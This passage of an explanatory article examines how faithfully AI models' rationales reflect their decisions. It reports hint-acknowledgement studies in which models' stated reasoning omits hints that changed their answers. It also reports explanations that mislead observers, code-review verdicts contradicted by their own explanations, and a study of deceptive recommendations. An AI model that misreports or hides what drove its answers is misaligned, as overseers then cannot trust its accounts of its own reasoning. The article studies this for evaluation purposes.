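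The 91.6% figure calls for some caution, however, because it covers only cases in which the model chose the correct label unaided, and there is no comparison with rationales for other pictures. The average BERTScore was 0.918 but only 0.514 after rescaling, about halfway between the scores for unrelated sentences and identical text.

Changing the evidence that a rationale cites is a more direct test. Lee and colleagues used an image editor to weaken the cited evidence and checked whether the model's confidence in its label fell. For the four larger models, confidence fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% for irrelevant edits. The cited evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than the rest of the image, but often not by much.

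### What explanations leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe the experiment, the prompt contained either a suggested answer or a set of examples in which the right answer was always option A. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the suggestion or the pattern changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention it. If every wording of a prompt contains the same suggestion, the rationales can all omit it and still agree perfectly.

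In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a newer version of the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these, depending on the model. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for rationale agreement because researchers usually measure it on the text that accompanies the answer. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

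There is a good reply to all this, which is that explanations don't have to be complete to be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees one case and the first model's answer to it. It then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, such as a heart patient of a different age, both with and without the explanation. The score is

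(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. All 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer. This is fairly strong evidence that explanations contain information about how models decide. The same method could also test whether a reason that recurs across wordings predicts behaviour better than one that doesn't.

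Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active intervention because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. If they had only reworded the original dilemma, the model might well have given the same principle every time. Equivalent prompts keep the facts fixed, so comparing the answers can't show which facts mattered.

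Disagreements between equivalent prompts can sometimes show that the wording mattered. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test explanations by editing prompts and measuring the effect, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the function does, so the prompts are equivalent for this question, and the model's inconsistency let the researchers identify the names as a cause of the mistake.

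Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable next step. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools for reading a model's internal activations and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

### Reasons that contradict their own labels

A rationale can also fail to support the label it accompanies. Neither label agreement nor rationale agreement detects this lack of coherence. If a model rejected a program under three wordings of the prompt and explained each time that the program meets every requirement, both agreement scores would be perfect.

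This kind of contradiction occurs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* had five models judge whether programs met their requirements and explain their verdicts. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported its verdict, without judging the program itself.

| Model | Contradictions | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Verdict "no", favourable explanation (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Verdict "yes", critical explanation (88%) |
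| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Verdict "yes", critical explanation (73%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | Verdict "yes", critical explanation (72%) |

Contradictions were uncommon across more than 1,400 programs and two prompts that asked for explanations. GPT-4o's count may be low partly because it was checking its own work. All of these models are old, but they still show that contradictions can run in different directions. Someone who read only GPT-4o's explanations would have accepted programs that it rejected, while someone who read only Gemini's would have rejected programs that it accepted.

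Asking for a corrected program as well didn't reliably improve the explanations. On one benchmark, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 60 to 89 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

However, coherence is a weak test, because a rationale can be coherent without explaining anything. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) describes a common way to measure coherence, which is how much a rationale helps an observer guess the model's label. A rationale that only restates the label, such as "This is sarcastic because it is sarcastic", should score highest on this measure. *FRAME* uses this case to check whether the metrics work, and notes that such metrics can't fully capture faithfulness.

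A coherent rationale for a correct label can still give the wrong cause. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation named the right symptom, such as incorrect output, 95–100% of the time, but the right type of bug only 58–71% of the time. The second figure may be too low. In the paper's example, a loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation identifies that condition and gives the correct one, which is enough for a programmer to fix the bug, but it counts as a mismatch because it describes the fault as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

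### When instability is a defect

If every item has exactly one right label, then whenever two wordings produce different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. Two wordings that disagree on 20% of items must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. In the balanced grid of ten pictures, a raw agreement of 0.867 limits average accuracy to at most 0.933. High agreement doesn't set a comparable lower limit on accuracy.

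The argument depends on each item having one right label. That is plausible for the diagnosis of a tissue slide, where Zhang and colleagues call instability disqualifying, but much less plausible for sarcasm or persuasion. Lee and colleagues note that an image's persuasiveness varies with the viewer's personality and values, so several rationales for the same image can be valid. One could similarly argue that a model that calls the car picture sarcastic under one wording and a light joke under another has given two legitimate readings. People also change their reasons, and sometimes their labels, when they judge the same statement twice from different evidence.

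Ambiguity can justify variation between runs of the same prompt, but not a difference in how often a model gives a label under equivalent wordings. Suppose 60% of people find a picture sarcastic, and a model reflects this by answering "sarcastic" 60% of the time. It should then do so under every equivalent wording. Its answers would vary a lot, but no more across wordings than across repeated runs of one prompt. If it answers "sarcastic" 90% of the time under wording A and 30% under wording B, either the prompts aren't equivalent or the model is responding to something irrelevant.

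This comparison isn't available at temperature 0, because repeated runs hardly vary. A researcher can instead check whether the model's labels change more often on items that annotators disagree about. Suppose annotators disagree on 30 of 100 items and the model changes its label on 20. If 15 of those 20 are disputed, the model changes its label on half of the disputed items and 7% of the rest. If only six are disputed, it changes its label on 20% of each group, and its instability is unrelated to human disagreement.

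Even a strong overlap would have two possible explanations, since people may disagree because an item has two valid readings or because it is hard to make out. A blurred photograph, for example, could confuse both people and models without having two valid readings. To tell these cases apart, one could show annotators both of the model's labels with their rationales and ask whether each is acceptable. If they accept both, the model has found two readings, and if they reject one, it has made a mistake on a difficult item.

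Comparing several models is an easier way to check whether ambiguous items cause the inconsistency, because ambiguity should make different models change their answers on the same items. For each model, Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas on which reasoning before answering changed a deceptive recommendation to an honest one. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.17 on the Jaccard measure, and the researchers concluded that the changes depended more on each model's quirks than on the dilemmas. But the overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the lists. Two models that each changed on a random 30% of dilemmas would overlap by about 0.18, and two that each changed on a random 10% would overlap by about 0.05.

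Lee and colleagues come closest to testing what happens to rationales on disputed items. They took 246 pairs of images and messages on which four annotators had split two to two, and compared two models' rationales for these with rationales for clearer cases. After training on example rationales, the models' rationales for disputed items were about as coherent as the others, and about as well supported by the picture. But weakening the cited evidence lowered the models' confidence much less often:

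| Model, after training on rationales | Clearer items | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.4% | 50.6% |

A model that has settled on one valid reading should become less confident when the evidence for that reading weakens. Figures near 50% suggest that the cited evidence had little influence on the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that several cues may support a judgement on such items, so weakening one has little effect. The experiment used one training run and didn't reword the prompts, so it can't show whether these are also the items on which labels would change.

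Even when a model's answers vary because an item has more than one valid reading, someone who sees a single answer doesn't learn that the item is open to dispute. Prompts can avoid this by offering an answer such as "could be read either way". A model that gave this answer to the car picture under all three wordings would be consistent and would also reflect the ambiguity.
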